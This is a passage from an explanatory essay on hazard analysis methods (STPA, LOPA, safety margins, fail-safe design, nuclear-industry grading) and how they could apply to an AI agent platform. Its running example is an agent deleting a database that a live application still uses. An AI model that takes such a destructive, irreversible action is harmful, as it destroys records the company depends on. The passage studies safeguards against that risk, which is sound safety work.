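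This is a plausible common cause, and a company would not find it by testing its layers once. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe the drift at any company. They also expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, so a company shouldn't treat one team's list of hazards as complete.

### Safety margins and fail-safe design

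Other engineering strategies reduce risk without listing every scenario. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) collects more than 100 of them from fields such as nuclear engineering, medicine and military science, and applies some of them to systems built on language models. The paper argues that a full probabilistic analysis is impractical for these systems because nobody can list all possible harmful events or estimate their frequencies, especially when attackers adapt.

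Elevators and aircraft have a margin of strength so that unexpected loads are unlikely to damage them. Gutfraind and Bier suggest a similar margin for training data, with developers excluding borderline material to reduce the risk of copyright violations or deliberate contamination. They also suggest several different filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and fail-safe software that enters a safe state, such as handing over to a person, when something unusual happens.

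A fail-safe platform would refuse to delete the database whenever it could not tell whether a live application was using it. A safety margin could be a two-week deletion delay when staff are never away for more than four days. Both are cheap, and neither requires an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. Engineers can compare an elevator cable's strength with its load in the same units, but most agent safeguards have no such measure, so a company can tell that a two-week delay is safer than a four-day one but not whether two weeks is enough.

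The evidence for this approach is thin. In an earlier study of a system that answered questions from a knowledge base, reviewers looked for ways to reduce false answers. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or used another 31%. This shows that the list can suggest ideas, but not that those ideas reduced errors. Gutfraind and Bier themselves recommend moving towards probabilities as data accumulate, because using probabilities may lead to more cost-effective protection.

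### Does STPA find more hazards?

Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison to date, STPA had found all the scenarios the older methods found, and more. In her 2026 article, Leveson is more cautious about how STPA compares with hazard and operability studies, the usual source of scenarios for LOPA. She says very few scientific comparisons of the two exist, and many of those have weak methods.

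In her view, the best comparison concerned a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a hazard and operability study that produced 436 actions. The study missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which knew nothing of the fire, identified its causes and the corrective actions. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the first team and took less than half as long.

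This is good evidence that STPA can find a serious hazard that a competent team overlooked, but it comes from one system at one plant, and Leveson is assessing a method she developed. An STPA team might have missed the hazard at Moerdijk too. Everyone there believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, because tests had once shown this and nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. STPA would have helped only if the team had recorded that belief as an assumption and someone had checked it after each change.

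### How much protection is enough

The main reply to Leveson is that a company also has to decide how much to spend on each hazard. STPA can show that the platform must not delete a database in use, but not whether one check is enough or whether the company should fix this problem before another. This is a serious problem for large systems. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), an analysis of helicopter operations or autonomous vehicles can produce up to a few thousand requirements.

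*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes ranking unsafe commands by their severity, the influence of whoever gives them and expert judgement. A ranking helps a company decide which commands to address first, but not when it has addressed enough of them. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no frequency data and did not want to give a false impression of precision.

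STPA can instead supply scenarios for LOPA to grade. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, similarly suggests using STPA's scenarios as inputs to risk assessments. Suppose the company switches its live application to a new database once every two years, and staff forget to change the label before the next clean-up 1 time in 10. Without further protection, it would lose records at this rate:

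0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 losses a year

That is 500 times the target of 0.0001. The platform's check on live connections would need a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.002, which falls in safety integrity level (SIL) 2, even if no other scenario used any of the target. The company could use its own records to estimate how often staff forget the label, which is easier than estimating how often an agent will misunderstand a task.

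### Combining the methods in nuclear plants

The most developed combinations come from the nuclear industry. In NEI's draft guidance, engineers first use the plant's existing risk model to calculate how much more often the reactor core would suffer damage if a digital safety system failed completely. An increase of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year gives grade A, the strictest. Each tenfold reduction lowers the grade by one, down to D. If the increase is above 1 in 1,000 a year, the engineers must change the design. A second scale, for large early releases of radioactive material, has limits ten times lower, and the stricter result of the two scales applies.

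The engineers then use STPA to find the scenarios and score the measures against each one. The scores must reach a benchmark for the grade. The engineers don't have to estimate a probability for every software fault, because the grade depends only on what would happen if the whole system failed. But NEI describes the resulting risk reduction as qualitative, so meeting the benchmark for grade A does not show that the system has a particular PFD.

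*Risk-Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) presents a related method from EPRI, an American electricity research institute. The method combines STPA with fault trees to set risk reduction targets, then uses a reliability method based on IEC 61508 to choose the protection. Gibson says EPRI validated it in blind studies and workshops. In 2023, NEI asked the US nuclear regulator to review and endorse a later draft of NEI's own guidance.

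*A novel method for safety analysis of Cyber Physical Systems* (Bolbot et al., 2020) lists studies from outside the nuclear industry that combine STPA with fault trees, failure mode analysis or Bayesian networks, all for physical systems. A company that adapted NEI's approach to agents could calculate its losses if all the platform's deletion controls failed, and use the result to decide how rigorously to check every unsafe command. A nuclear plant already has a detailed risk model for that calculation, but the company would have to build one, starting with how often its agents attempt something harmful.
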